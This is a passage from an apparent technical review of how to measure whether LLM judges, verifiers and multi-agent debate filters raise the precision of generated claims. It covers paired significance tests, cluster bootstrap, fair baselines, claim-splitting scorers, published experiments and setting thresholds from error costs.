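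If the stage only filters and comes at the end of a system, the system outputs the whole pool without it, so the third comparison gives the same result as the first. The results differ when other components react to the stage. In CLAIR-Fin, attacks lead to redrafts, so the judge would receive different sentences without the debate, and the third comparison measures redrafting and filtering together.

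A small difference after removal doesn't prove that the stage filters badly either. A later check may catch the same false claims.

### The measurement, step by step

1. Sample questions or documents from those that the system will handle in use, and take all their claims. The sample then has a realistic base rate.
2. Have people label each claim as true, false or impossible to settle, without seeing the filter's verdict. For a groundedness filter, they label whether the evidence supports the claim.
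3. Fix the cohort, which is the list of claims that every method must rule on. Nobody may remove a claim later because a method failed on it.
4. Run the stage and the baselines on the whole list, several times if their verdicts vary.
5. Report all four counts (true claims kept and dropped, false claims kept and dropped), and count abstentions on true and on false claims separately.
6. Calculate an interval for the difference between the methods. Pair their verdicts on each claim and keep claims from the same question or document together.

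Dropped claims need labels as well as kept ones, because recall and the false-acceptance rate depend on both. If there are too many claims to label, people can label a random sample from each group and scale the results up to the group's full size. The labellers shouldn't know which group a claim came from, since knowing that several judges approved it may make it seem more convincing than it is.

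Repeated runs matter because the same system can produce different verdicts. In Ji's experiments, repeated runs of an unchanged panel on 120 claims differed by about 3.3 points. On SciFact, accuracy ranged from 73.2% to 81.2% depending only on the three agents' speaking order.

The choice of judge model and the wording of its prompt add further variation. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated how much uncertainty analysts miss when they ignore these choices. In tests on safety and political ideology, the usual standard error (how far a result would typically vary between samples) was 53% to 70% too small. Checking more claims doesn't solve this problem, because every claim goes through the same judge and prompt.

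The four counts let readers calculate everything else. Elasky and colleagues publish them for critics that endorse or dispute another model's answer to ARC puzzles, which require finding the rule behind a set of grids. Their counts imply these rates:

| Models | Base rate | Precision | Recall | False-acceptance rate | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 62.5% | 88.1% | 98.7% | 22% | 4.5 |
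| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 60.5% | 74.4% | 97.2% | 51% | 1.9 |

Both critics accept nearly all the correct answers, but the critic in the Claude pairing also accepts half of the wrong ones, which recall doesn't measure. Each false-acceptance rate is based on only about 45 wrong answers, and the two critics saw different answers, so the table doesn't establish which is better in general.

Abstentions need their own counts because an accuracy score and a filter can treat them differently. Ji counts every abstention as an error. One rewritten prompt raised the panel's accuracy by 5.8 points on 120 claims by fixing seven errors, all of them abstentions. Where the correct label was "not grounded", a filter that requires positive evidence would have excluded the claim both before and after the change, so the gain in accuracy wouldn't affect what the filter keeps.

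### Could the difference be luck?

The single judge and the debate assess the same claims and reach the same verdict on most of them. McNemar's test compares the two methods using only the claims that one gets right and the other gets wrong.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) has a simple example with 20 problems. A new method solves eight problems that the old one gets wrong, and fails on one that the old one gets right. On the other eleven, both are right or both are wrong. If the methods were equally good, each of the nine disagreements would be like a coin toss. Nine tosses split at least as unevenly as 8 to 1 about 3.9% of the time, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference.

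A filter needs two of these tests, one for true claims and one for false claims. A single test on all the claims would mix false rejections with false acceptances, and only the counts for each class show whether the filter became more accurate or just stricter. For the 100 claims, suppose the disagreements look like this:

| | Only the debate is right | Only the single judge is right | Probability of a split this uneven by luck |
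|---|---|---|---|
| 30 false claims | 8 | 2 | 11% |
| 70 true claims | 2 | 5 | 45% |

The debate drops eight false claims that the single judge keeps, but keeps two that the single judge drops. By the usual 5% standard, this difference could be luck. For small samples, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a less conservative version of the test, called mid-p. It gives a p-value of 6.5% for the false claims, which is still above 5%.

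The remedy is more false claims. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of cases that a paired comparison needs:

cases needed = 7.85 × variance of the paired differences ÷ (expected difference)²

The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. In the example, the false-acceptance rate is expected to fall from 50% to 30%, a difference of 0.2. The two methods disagree on a third of the false claims, so the variance is 0.333 − 0.2² = 0.293. The formula then gives a required sample of about 58 false claims. Finding that many takes about 190 claims if 70% of the claims in the pool are true, and about 1,150 if 95% are true.

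McNemar's test can't compare precision directly, because the two filters keep different sets of claims. A cluster bootstrap can. It estimates how much the result would vary if the researchers had happened to sample other documents:

1. Draw a document at random from the test set, put it back, and draw again until there are as many documents as before. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
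2. Calculate the precision of both filters on all the claims in the drawn documents, and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

The interval for the six-point gain would run from about −1 to +13 points if all 100 claims were independent, but claims from the same document usually aren't. For example, an outdated yearbook can mislead a judge about a region's population, main towns and economy, and those three errors provide less information than three errors from different documents would.

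Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much grouping related questions changes the standard error for single models without debate. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was 1.34 points when he grouped questions by passage and 0.44 when he treated them as independent. A test with about a ninth as many independent questions would give the larger error. On RACE-H, another reading test, grouping raised the standard error by only 10%. Researchers can't tell in advance how much grouping will matter, so they should always group related claims.

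Grouping questions or claims can change the conclusions of a comparison. Kotawala examined the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a test with about 12,000 questions. Four were too small for the test to detect reliably, and the number rose to six after he grouped the questions by subject. McNemar's test has the same problem with grouped claims, and the medical study *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* describes a version adjusted for them.

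Trying several systems and reporting the best one also makes it more likely that the reported result is due to luck. The rewritten prompt fixed seven of Ji's errors and broke no correct rulings, a split that luck alone would produce 1.6% of the time. But that prompt was the best of seven alternatives, and correcting for the seven attempts raises the figure to about 11%.

### A fair opponent

A debate can beat a single judge because it uses a better model, more computation or more documents. Measuring what the debate itself adds requires giving the single judge the same model, number of model calls and evidence.

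Ji compared a panel running on GPT-5.5 Chat with a single judge running on GPT-5 mini. On VitaminC, the panel was 8.5 points better. When a stronger reasoning model replaced GPT-5 mini, Ji reports that the panel was 1.3 points worse, but the published accuracies of 85.3% and 90.9% would put it 5.6 points behind, so the exact gap is unclear. Either way, the apparent benefit of debate disappeared. Ji acknowledges that the study lacks the decisive comparison, which is with a single GPT-5.5 Chat judge.

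The debate in *VeRA* used up to 25 calls for each candidate answer, while the single judge used one. A fairer baseline would collect 25 independent verdicts and accept an answer only if enough of them were favourable. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from exchanging arguments and how much from repeated checking.

When agents search during the debate, as in *Tool-MAD*, the single judge should also receive every document they find. If it then performs as well as the debate, the debate improved the search rather than the ruling.

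A stage can also raise precision just by becoming stricter, so a fair comparison sets both filters to the same recall. Matched claims are another way to check for strictness. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), which tests whether judges notice outdated documents, pairs cases that contain a fault with similar cases that don't. It subtracts the false alarm rate from the rate of caught faults, so a judge that objects to everything scores zero. For the 100 claims, the filter drops 70% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones, so the same subtraction gives 60 percentage points.

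### Test sets and labels that flatter the filter

Many test sets contain equal numbers of true and false claims. All six of Ji's test sets do, and Ji warns that this balance may remove the natural base rates. The example filter would have 75% precision on a balanced set, but 98% on a pool where 95% of the claims are true.

Balanced sets are still useful because they contain many false claims, so they measure the false-acceptance rate more precisely than a natural sample of the same size. Researchers can take recall and the false-acceptance rate from the balanced set and put them into the odds formula with the base rate of the real pool. This works only if the false claims in the test are as hard to detect as those in the real pool. Claims made false by changing a date, for example, may be easier or harder to detect than a model's own mistakes.

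Labels from a language model cause a different problem, because the model's mistakes are treated as truth in the results. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a claim filter, without debate, for questions that require several documents. A language model assigned the labels used to adjust and test the filter. It saw the reference answer, which made its task easier than the filter's, but it could still make mistakes.

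Such mistakes distort measured precision most when the labelling model and the judge are related. Suppose both make the same mistakes, and the labelling model marks five of the nine false claims that the filter kept as true. The measured precision becomes 68 ÷ 72, or 94.4%, although the real figure is still 87.5%. A human check of a random sample from the whole pool might miss most of the shared mistakes because they are concentrated among the kept claims, so the check should also include a separate sample of kept claims.

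Removing claims with unreadable verdicts from the evaluation can also make a system look better than it is because, as Shu found, they are disproportionately the claims on which the judges disagreed. A filter in use has to handle these claims somehow, usually by dropping them, so the evaluation should treat them the same way.

### Scoring long texts claim by claim

A long report may contain hundreds of claims. The usual way to score long texts goes back to FActScore (Min et al., 2023), which splits a text into atomic facts, each with one piece of information, and checks them against a knowledge source. The score is the share of facts that the source supports. The answer about the Zhuang has four claims, one of them false, so it would score 75%.

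FActScore therefore measures precision, or more exactly, groundedness in the chosen source. Researchers can score a text before and after filtering and compare the results. However, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) points out that the original method suits only biographies. Several newer scorers cover other subjects, and none of those below relies on debate.

SAFE, from 2024, rewrites vague references such as "they", discards claims it rates as irrelevant, and searches the web for evidence on the rest. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), FaStFact works on larger chunks of text and skips the search for claims it can already judge with confidence. This saves money, but FaStFact then never checks its confident mistakes against evidence.

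*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) scores expert reports in 13 fields and also checks claims that have no citation of their own. If a sentence depends on an earlier one, it is checked against the earlier sentence's source. The verdict depends on the sources the report cites, so this too measures groundedness.

All these scorers can make errors when they split an answer into claims, before they check any facts. *TriQua* (2026) lists lost context, ambiguity, too many tiny claims, and changes in meaning as typical errors. Too much splitting inflates the score when it turns one true statement into several trivial ones. If one of the three true claims about the Zhuang is split into five, the answer has seven true claims and one false one, and its score rises from 75% to 87.5% without any change to the text.

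If the splitter changes the meaning of the text, it can hide an error. *DecMetrics* (2025) gives the example of a date of birth. If the text has the wrong date and the splitter writes the right one, the scorer will find support for a claim that the text never made.

Modern splitters seem to make few errors of this kind on familiar material. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of its authors hand-checked 410 claims from 15 answers, mostly about science and geography. They found one claim that misrepresented the answer and 13 that made no sense without their context. The sample covers few answers, and the checkers had built the system, so the error rate elsewhere could well be higher.

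Missing claims are a bigger concern. In tests by Han and colleagues, GPT-5.2 extracted 96.3% of the claims that experts had marked when it worked in small batches, but the cheaper configuration they adopted extracted only 90.7%. If a filter then keeps 90% of the true claims it receives, about 82% of the true claims in the text survive both steps. Recall measured only on the extracted claims would still be 90%.

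SAFE's relevance check is meant to remove some claims, but Song and colleagues argue in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that it also removes many verifiable ones. If those claims are false more often than average, removing them raises the precision score without making the output more accurate.

A precision score also rewards short answers. A system that deletes everything except "The Zhuang are the largest minority" scores 100%. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) describes VeriFact, which therefore adds a set of facts that a good answer should contain. *EAVer* (2026) instead compares the extracted claims with a gold list of the claims in the answer, and lowers its extraction score for both missing and extra ones. Because this list covers only claims in the answer, it can reveal what the splitter missed but not what the answer left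 out.

*EAVer* matches claims by how similar their wording is, which is risky for numbers. "Their population exceeds 18 million" and "their population exceeds 19 million" differ by one character, so the program could match them even though only one is in the answer.

The final verdicts on support are imperfect too. In the configuration Han and colleagues adopted, the checker reached an F1 of 87.25 against expert labels. With that many scoring mistakes, a one-point gain from filtering means little unless people have checked the claims on which the scores before and after filtering differ.

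The measured change in precision also depends on how a study averages its scores. Suppose one answer has 40 claims, 38 of them true, and another has 4 claims, 2 of them true. The precision over all claims is 40 ÷ 44, or 90.9%, but the average of the two answers' scores is 72.5%. A filter that improves only the short answer would raise the first number much less than the second. The average over answers is the better measure of how reliable a typical answer is, while the odds formula requires the counts over all claims.

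## How much does filtering raise precision in published experiments?

The clearest evidence of a large gain comes from competition mathematics, where researchers know the correct answer to every problem. *When Wrong Answers Look Right*, by Sun, Xu and colleagues, presents a debate filter called AEGIS-D, and an appendix to *VeRA* reports the results run by run. The papers share two authors and report the same numbers from the same experiment, so it shouldn't be counted twice.

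### Competition mathematics

The test uses 58 hard problems in combinatorics, number theory and algebra, at about the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each problem comes with one correct answer, which the researchers checked by hand, and two or three wrong ones. This gives 195 candidate answers, 58 correct and 137 wrong, so precision without a filter is 29.7%. The labels record whether each answer is correct, regardless of what any document says.

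Five agents examine each answer. One checks the algebra, one checks whether the theorems apply, one solves the problem independently, one checks boundary cases and optimality, and one tests the result with numbers or symbolic calculation. Before the agents communicate, each one restates the claim, lists ways it could fail, runs its own check and considers the strongest argument against its view. It then records one of three assessments: the evidence supports the answer, the evidence refutes the answer, or the reasoning is insufficient but nothing refutes the answer.

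The debate lasts up to five rounds. In each round, the agents see the current votes, a digest of their disagreements, challenges from a scheduler, and messages from one another. Every agent must respond to an opposing claim and run a new check. Only short summaries pass to the next round, with at most 400 characters for each earlier rationale. A unanimous vote can end the debate after two full rounds.

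AEGIS-D accepts an answer only if it receives at least three "supported" assessments. If two agents support an answer and the other three find the reasoning insufficient but can't refute it, AEGIS-D rejects the answer, whereas a non-refutation rule would accept it.

The researchers ran the debate three times and compared it with three runs of a single judge:

| Run | Correct answers accepted (of 58) | Wrong answers accepted (of 137) | Precision |
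|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge 1 | 30 | 25 | 54.5% |
| Single judge 2 | 28 | 23 | 54.9% |
| Single judge 3 | 33 | 26 | 55.9% |
| Debate 1 | 37 | 4 | 90.2% |
| Debate 2 | 36 | 3 | 92.3% |
| Debate 3 | 38 | 2 | 95.0% |

Precision averaged 55.1% for the single judge and 92.5% for the debate. False acceptances fell from 24.7 to 3.0 per run, and recall rose from about 52% to 64%. The debate accepted fewer answers (40 against 55) but more correct ones. Greater strictness alone can't explain this, because a filter that only becomes stricter also loses correct answers.

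Dividing recall by the false-acceptance rate gives the odds multiplier. The single judge accepted 52.3% of the correct answers and 18.0% of the wrong ones, so its multiplier is about 2.9. The debate accepted 63.8% and 2.2%, so its multiplier is about 29. If the same error rates held in a pool where 70% of the answers were correct, precision would be about 87% after the single judge and 98.5% after the debate. In a pool where 5% were correct, it would be about 13% after the single judge and 60% after the debate.

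### How certain is the 92.5%?

In the first debate run, 37 of the 41 accepted answers were correct. If the 41 answers are independent, the 95% interval for precision is roughly 77% to 96%. In the first single-judge run, 30 of the 55 accepted answers were correct, and the same calculation gives about 42% to 67%. All three runs used the same 195 answers, so together they provide less than three times as much evidence as one run.

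The appendix doesn't list which answers each system accepted, so readers can't run McNemar's test on the results, but they can calculate the least favourable case for the debate, in which the 25 wrong answers the judge accepted and the 4 the debate accepted are all different. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 10,000 trials. The drop in false acceptances is therefore very unlikely to be luck, although this calculation ignores the possibility that wrong answers to the same problem are related.

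The improvement in recall is less certain. In the first runs, the judge rejected 28 correct answers and the debate rejected 21. If the two sets had few answers in common, chance could easily explain the difference.

The multiplier of 29 is also imprecise because it depends on few false acceptances. The three debate runs give multipliers of about 22, 28 and 45. Estimates of the filter's effect on another pool should use the lowest multiplier as well as the average.

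Sun and colleagues describe the candidate answers as hard to verify, but they don't explain in the abstract or appendix how they chose the wrong ones. If they picked answers that a single judge had already wrongly accepted, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit of debate.

In the third debate run, the system accepted 38 correct answers and only two wrong ones. Both wrong answers were to problems for which it also accepted the correct answer. Each problem in this test has only one correct answer, so two accepted answers to the same problem are a clear sign of error.

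If the system rejected all its answers to any problem where it had accepted more than one, it would keep 36 answers in the third run, all correct. In the other two runs, it would keep 34 correct answers and at most one wrong one. The researchers didn't test this rule. It also requires several candidate answers to each problem, which a system that checks a single report usually doesn't have.

### Where the mathematical gain came from

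The single judge and all five debate roles run on GPT-5.2, so the gain doesn't come from a stronger model. The debate accepted fewer wrong answers than the single judge, so the five agents can't have repeated all of the judge's mistakes.

But the debate used much more computation, with up to 25 model calls per answer compared with one for the other system. Both systems use GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort, which limits how long the model works on a problem before responding. The published comparison doesn't include a single judge at a higher setting, which would be an obvious alternative that needs less computation than the debate.

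Sun and colleagues also ran a 2×2 ablation, which tested all four combinations of two features. The first is assessment gating, their name for the rule that requires positive evidence, and the second is giving agents different roles instead of the same instructions. They report that repeated verification accounts for part of the reduction in false acceptances, and that these two features account for most of the rest.

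This suggests that the improvement doesn't come only from making more calls. But the abstract gives no counts for the four versions, and the *VeRA* appendix doesn't cover the ablation, so the size of each contribution is unclear.

Neither feature requires the agents to talk to one another. Five agents could each play a different role, vote once, and follow the same acceptance rule. The ablation, as the abstract describes it, therefore doesn't show how much of the gain, if any, comes from exchanging arguments. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (*When does debate help a weak judge?*) find that debate beats a single unopposed advocate on other tasks, in code, logic and mathematics, if the judge is capable enough.

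### Debating only the claims with thin evidence

CLAIR-Fin answers questions about the Bangladesh central bank's annual report. Most of its published metrics measure whether evidence from the report supports the answer.

The system decides which claims to debate by adding up fixed weights for the kinds of evidence it has found. The weights depend on the kind of claim:

| Kind of claim | Table cell | Calculated figure | Prose | Chart |
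|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact number | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Trend | 0.45 | – | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Cause | 0.25 | – | 0.75 | – |
| Ratio | 0.40 | 0.60 | – | – |

If the total is below 0.75, the agents debate the claim. An exact inflation rate supported only by a table cell scores 0.55, so it goes to debate. If the system can also calculate a relevant figure from the table, the total rises to 0.85 and the claim skips the debate. Several items of the same kind count only once, so three charts still add 0.05 to a claim about an exact number.

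A claim about a cause needs only one prose passage. The passage scores exactly 0.75, which isn't below the threshold, so the claim goes straight to the final audit. As a result, the critic is least likely to review claims that overstate a cause, even though this is one of the six errors it is meant to catch. Faria and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

About 65% of claims went to debate. Faria and colleagues tested each part of the system by removing it and running the 500 questions again. They also tested simpler systems that search the report and write an answer without debate. One of these, HyDE, first drafts a hypothetical answer, then searches for passages that resemble it.

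| Version | Faithfulness | Exactly correct answers | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.889 | 59.2% | 94.6% |
| No debate | 0.770 | 52.4% | 89.6% |
| No final audit | 0.845 | 56.1% | 93.5% |
| No evidence check before the critic | 0.857 | 54.8% | 92.2% |
| No special weights for evidence | 0.883 | 58.5% | 94.0% |
| Plain search and answer | 0.780 | – | – |
| HyDE | 0.874 | – | – |

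Removing the debate lowered faithfulness by 0.119, more than any other change. Faithfulness is a language model's rating of how well the retrieved material supports the output. Without the debate, the system scored slightly worse than plain search (0.770 against 0.780). The rest of the pipeline seems to depend on the debate, so we can't use the 0.119 drop to estimate how much debate would add to an ordinary search system.

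HyDE came within 0.015 of the full system, so better retrieval may provide much of the improvement over plain search without nine agents. Faria and colleagues didn't measure the cost of the extra model calls.

The share of exactly correct answers is closer to measuring truth, although the correct answers also come from the report. It rose with debate from 262 to 296 of the 500 questions, a gain of 6.8 percentage points. If the two sets of answers were independent, the 95% interval for this difference would be about 1 to 13 points.

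The debate also increased the number of questions the system answered from 448 to 473, and the share of its answers that were correct rose from about 58% to 63%. Redrafting probably explains the extra answers, since a redraft can pass the audit where the system would otherwise have abstained.

Differences of around one point may be variation between runs. Without the final audit, the system answered slightly fewer questions (93.5% against 94.6%), although removing a stage whose main job is to block claims should have let it answer more. The effect of the special weights is even smaller.

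Faria and colleagues also report a "faithfulness rate", which they define as the share of published claims that pass the check on their citations. It rose from 68.2% without debate to 78.3% with it. We might expect 100%, since the final audit is supposed to block any claim that fails this check. The total may include claims on which the system abstained, in which case the figure would be an acceptance rate rather than precision.

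All the questions come from one institution's reporting, and a model scored faithfulness with methods similar to the system's own checks. Two outside banking experts also rated the answers, but their ratings don't include counts of true and false claims before and after filtering. The experiment's only comparison was between debate and no debate, so it can't show whether choosing claims and extending difficult debates works better than giving every claim the same number of rounds.

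### Removing a verifier from a security agent

A verification stage can also work without debate. Moutesidis (2026), in *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, tested such a stage in an AI agent that looks for security flaws in software. Before a finding enters the agent's report, a second model compares it with the recorded evidence, and ordinary code enforces the verdict.

Moutesidis pre-registered the main study, fixing the design, measures and statistical tests before the first run. This makes it harder to search the results afterwards for a favourable comparison. The agent ran ten times with the stage and ten times without it, in random order, on a practice application with deliberate flaws.

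Median precision was 47.1% with the stage and 35.3% without it. The Mann–Whitney test compares each run with the stage to each run without it, giving 100 pairs. The run with the stage had higher precision in 81 of them, counting a tie as half. If the stage had no effect, a result at least this favourable would occur about 0.9% of the time.

Still, the worst run with the stage reached 29.4% and the best run without it reached 47.6%, so comparing a single run of each version could have given the opposite result.

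The filter probably caused only part of the difference. In the median run, it removed two findings. Removing two false findings from a typical unfiltered report of 17 or 18 would raise precision from about 35% to 40%, not 47%. Each run also produced its own findings, so the runs with the filter may have started with more true ones. The verifier can also restore true findings that another part of the system has wrongly marked as false.

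A larger follow-up, with 40 runs on two practice applications, separated the model verifier from the fixed rules in the code. On the application from the main study, median precision was:

| | No model verifier | Model verifier |
|---|---|---|
| No fixed rules | 40.0% | 44.4% |
| Fixed rules | 31.2% | 50.0% |

Each number comes from only five runs, so the exact differences are uncertain. But the records of individual decisions show that the verifier removed 29 findings across the 40 runs, while the fixed rules removed none. On the second application, precision was already close to 100% in all four versions, so a filter could barely raise it.

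For this follow-up, a separate model rated all 561 findings without knowing which version had produced them or whether the filter had rejected them. Because the ratings include rejected findings, we can calculate both error rates. The version with both components kept 76 of 81 true findings (94%) and about 77% of the false ones. Its odds multiplier is therefore only about 1.2, compared with 29 for the mathematical debate.

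The experiments differ in their models, claims and amount of checking, so the comparison reflects the two tasks and setups more than the effect of debate. It does show that a verifier improves a pool very little if the verifier rarely rejects anything. The ratings concern whether the findings are true, but they came from a model in the same family as the agent. Moutesidis planned a blind human review of both studies, but it was still pending at publication, so he calls the precision results supporting evidence.

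Fixed rules can matter more in other systems. *FactReview* (2026) checks claims in scientific papers without debate, by searching the literature, inspecting the experimental design, and running code. Normally, a program uses fixed rules to decide each claim's final status. When a language model made that decision instead, the rate of false support (claims wrongly marked as supported) rose from 6.8% to 12.4%. Removing the check on experimental design raised it to 12.7%.

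### Too few cases to see a difference

*Beyond Self-Critique* (Eze, 2026) found no clear improvement from opposing roles. Its system, VerifyAgent, checks research hypotheses against published literature. An Advocate looks for support, a Skeptic looks for problems, and an Arbitrator marks each claim as supported, contested, refuted or unknown. All three roles run on DeepSeek-R1-32B.

The Advocate and the Skeptic work separately, although Eze calls this a debate. Each sees the other's claims only if the system detects that their claims are very similar and makes them try again. The process stopped after one round in most of the tests.

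The system must quote a short passage from a paper's abstract to mark a claim as supported. An entailment classifier and a measure of textual similarity then compare the claim with the passage. The reported hallucination rate comes from this kind of automatic check, so it measures groundedness rather than truth.

The tests covered 40 hypotheses about language models and multi-agent systems. The hallucination rate was 21.7% with the opposing roles (38 runs) and 25.9% when a single model criticised its own work (34 runs). The 4.2-point difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.613). The reported standard errors imply a 95% interval in which the rate with opposing roles is anywhere from roughly 21 points lower to 12 points higher.

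If the true difference is 4.2 points and results vary as much as they did here, a much larger test, with about 1,100 hypotheses per method, would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting it. Comparing both methods on the same claims could reduce that number.

The roles did change the discussion, with VerifyAgent marking 22.0% of claims as contested, compared with 15.4% in a debate between agents with similar instructions. This is useful only if those claims deserved to be contested, which the experiment didn't test.

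### Results by type of measure

The comparison below leaves out acceptance rates because they can greatly overstate the share of usable items. In *VeriMath* (2026), which generates and checks mathematics exam questions, the automatic verifier accepted 94.0% of the items, but only about 56% passed expert review. The experts also required the right topic, a suitable level and clear wording, so the gap doesn't measure mathematical errors alone.

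The table below groups the results by what they measure. It also includes the contract study by Yadav and Gurugubelli. Percentages aren't comparable across groups, and the pools and baselines differ even within the precision group.

| Measure | Study and domain | Debate? | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Precision** | | | | |
| Accepted answers that are correct | Sun and colleagues, competition mathematics | Yes | Single judge → debate | 55.1% → 92.5% |
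| Reported findings that a model rated true | Moutesidis, software security | No | Without → with the stage | 35.3% → 47.1% (medians) |
| Reported clauses that the contract contains | Yadav and Gurugubelli, contracts | Yes | Single extraction → full pipeline | About 71% → 82% |
| **Correct answers** | | | | |
| Exactly correct answers | Faria and colleagues, central-bank report | Yes | Without → with debate | 52.4% → 59.2% |
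| **Support from evidence** | | | | |
| Faithfulness score | Faria and colleagues, central-bank report | Yes | Without → with debate | 0.770 → 0.889 |
| **Error rates (lower is better)** | | | | |
| Hallucination rate, based on quoted passages | Eze, research hypotheses | Opposing roles, little exchange | Self-criticism → opposing roles | 25.9% → 21.7%, not significant |
| Claims wrongly marked as supported | *FactReview*, scientific papers | No | Without → with the design check | 12.7% → 6.8% |

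## How many true claims does filtering discard, and where should the threshold be set?

The mathematical debate that raised precision to 92.5% also rejected more than a third of the correct answers (21 of 58 in its first run). Precision doesn't measure these losses. If 70 of 100 claims are true, a filter that keeps one true claim and discards the rest has 100% precision but 1.4% recall.

Most filters keep more than one claim but not all of them. Suppose a judge gives each of the 100 claims a probability of being true, and the filter keeps every claim above a threshold. The last two columns show the result of keeping a group and all the groups above it.

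| Judge's probability | Claims in group | True claims in group | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 38 | 95% | 54% |
| 0.80 | 20 | 16 | 90% | 77% |
| 0.60 | 15 | 9 | 84% | 90% |
| 0.40 | 10 | 4 | 79% | 96% |
| 0.20 | 15 | 3 | 70% | 100% |

A lower threshold raises recall and lowers precision. The best row in the table depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the table doesn't measure.

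### Deriving the threshold from the costs

Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *a* the cost of a false acceptance and *r* the cost of a false rejection. Keeping the claim does harm only if it is false, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × a. Dropping it does harm only if it is true, so the expected cost is p × r. Keeping is cheaper when (1 − p) × a is less than p × r, which rearranges to:

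keep the claim if p > a ÷ (a + r)

The threshold is 9 ÷ 10 = 0.9 if a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection, and 0.5 if the two are equally bad.

With a penalty of 9 for each false claim accepted and 1 for each true claim lost, the filter should keep only the top group in the table. It then accepts 2 false claims and loses 32 true ones, for a total penalty of 2 × 9 + 32 = 50. Adding the 0.80 group would recover 16 true claims but admit 4 more false ones, raising the total to 6 × 9 + 16 = 70.

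Keeping both groups would still give exactly 90% precision. A team aiming for 90% precision would therefore keep the second group and incur a loss of 70, the same as if it had dropped the whole pool. The formula applies the 0.9 threshold to each claim separately, but this team would be applying it to the average of all kept claims.

The harm from an error can vary within one document. In a discharge summary, a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong ward number, so claims about doses deserve a higher threshold. The formula also assumes that each error does harm independently. This fails when one claim qualifies another. If the filter drops "only within 50 miles", for example, a true claim about a contract can become misleading.

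### When the judge may abstain

A judge that may abstain can raise its accuracy by avoiding hard claims. Its accuracy figure is therefore incomplete without its coverage, the share of claims on which it rules, just as precision is incomplete without recall. If the judge in the example rules on every claim and accepts those above 0.5, it is correct on about 81 of 100. If it rules only on the 0.95 and 0.20 groups, it is correct on about 50 of 55, or 91%, but coverage falls to 55%.

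What an abstention costs depends on what happens to the claim next. If the system drops it, losing a true claim costs the same as an outright rejection. If the system sends it to a person who always finds the right answer at a cost of *h* per claim, there are two thresholds:

- keep the claim if p > 1 − h ÷ a
- drop the claim if p < h ÷ r
- ask the person about everything in between

With a = 9, r = 1 and h = 0.5, the filter keeps claims above 0.944 and drops those below 0.5. The person reviews the 35 claims in the 0.80 and 0.60 groups, which reduces the total loss from 50 to 42.5. If h, the loss assigned to each review, is above 0.9, review never reduces the total.

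### Can the judge's confidence be trusted?

These thresholds work only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of the claims given a probability of 0.9 are true. If an overconfident judge gives 0.95 to the claims in the 0.80 group, the filter keeps them and the loss rises from 50 to 70, even though the threshold is the same.

Labelled claims can be used to convert a panel's votes into probabilities. Suppose that 70% of the claims in a pool are true, and that 92% of those the panel accepts unanimously are true. Unanimous claims then pass the 0.9 threshold. In a pool where only half the claims are true, the odds formula gives a unanimously accepted claim an 83% chance of being true, so the filter should drop it. A rule such as "keep if unanimous" therefore needs rechecking when the base rate changes.

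Another possible source of confidence is the probability a language model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) studied these probabilities in debates about what score an essay deserves. One GPT-4o-mini agent, the Constructor, argued for a score, and another, the Auditor, challenged the argument. GPT-5-mini then rated the reasoning and flagged critical failures such as invented evidence or contradictions.

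Low confidence predicted critical failures fairly well for the Constructor (AUROC 0.804) but much less well for the Auditor (0.634). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has lower confidence than a randomly chosen sound response, so 0.5 is chance. Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of summarising the token probabilities and reported the strongest, so both figures are probably somewhat too high.

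The Constructor's token probabilities were also about 0.05 higher than the Auditor's through the middle of their responses. A judge that compared their raw confidence would therefore tend to favour the claim's defender over its critic, whatever they argued.

These results don't show that the probabilities are calibrated. AUROC measures only the ranking, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged. A filter with a threshold of 0.9, however, would then drop everything. The experiment also compared confidence with another model's assessment of the reasoning, not with the truth of a claim.

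### Setting the threshold from labelled answers

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, avoid the need for calibrated probabilities. Their method, which involves no debate, works with any score that ranks claims, and uses labelled answers to find the threshold:

1. Generate answers to a set of questions, split them into claims, and give each claim a score.
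2. Have people label every claim as true or false.
3. For each answer, find the highest score of any false claim. A threshold at that score removes all the false claims in the answer, if the filter keeps only claims that score higher.
4. Sort these highest scores from low to high. With *n* answers and a target of 1 − α, take the score at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
5. In new answers, keep only the claims that score above it.

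Suppose there are nine labelled answers and the target is 80%. The threshold is the eighth-lowest of the nine scores, because (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. If the three highest scores are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the threshold is 0.7. When the score of a new answer's highest-scoring false claim is added to the ranking, it is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the filter removes that claim and every other false claim in the answer.

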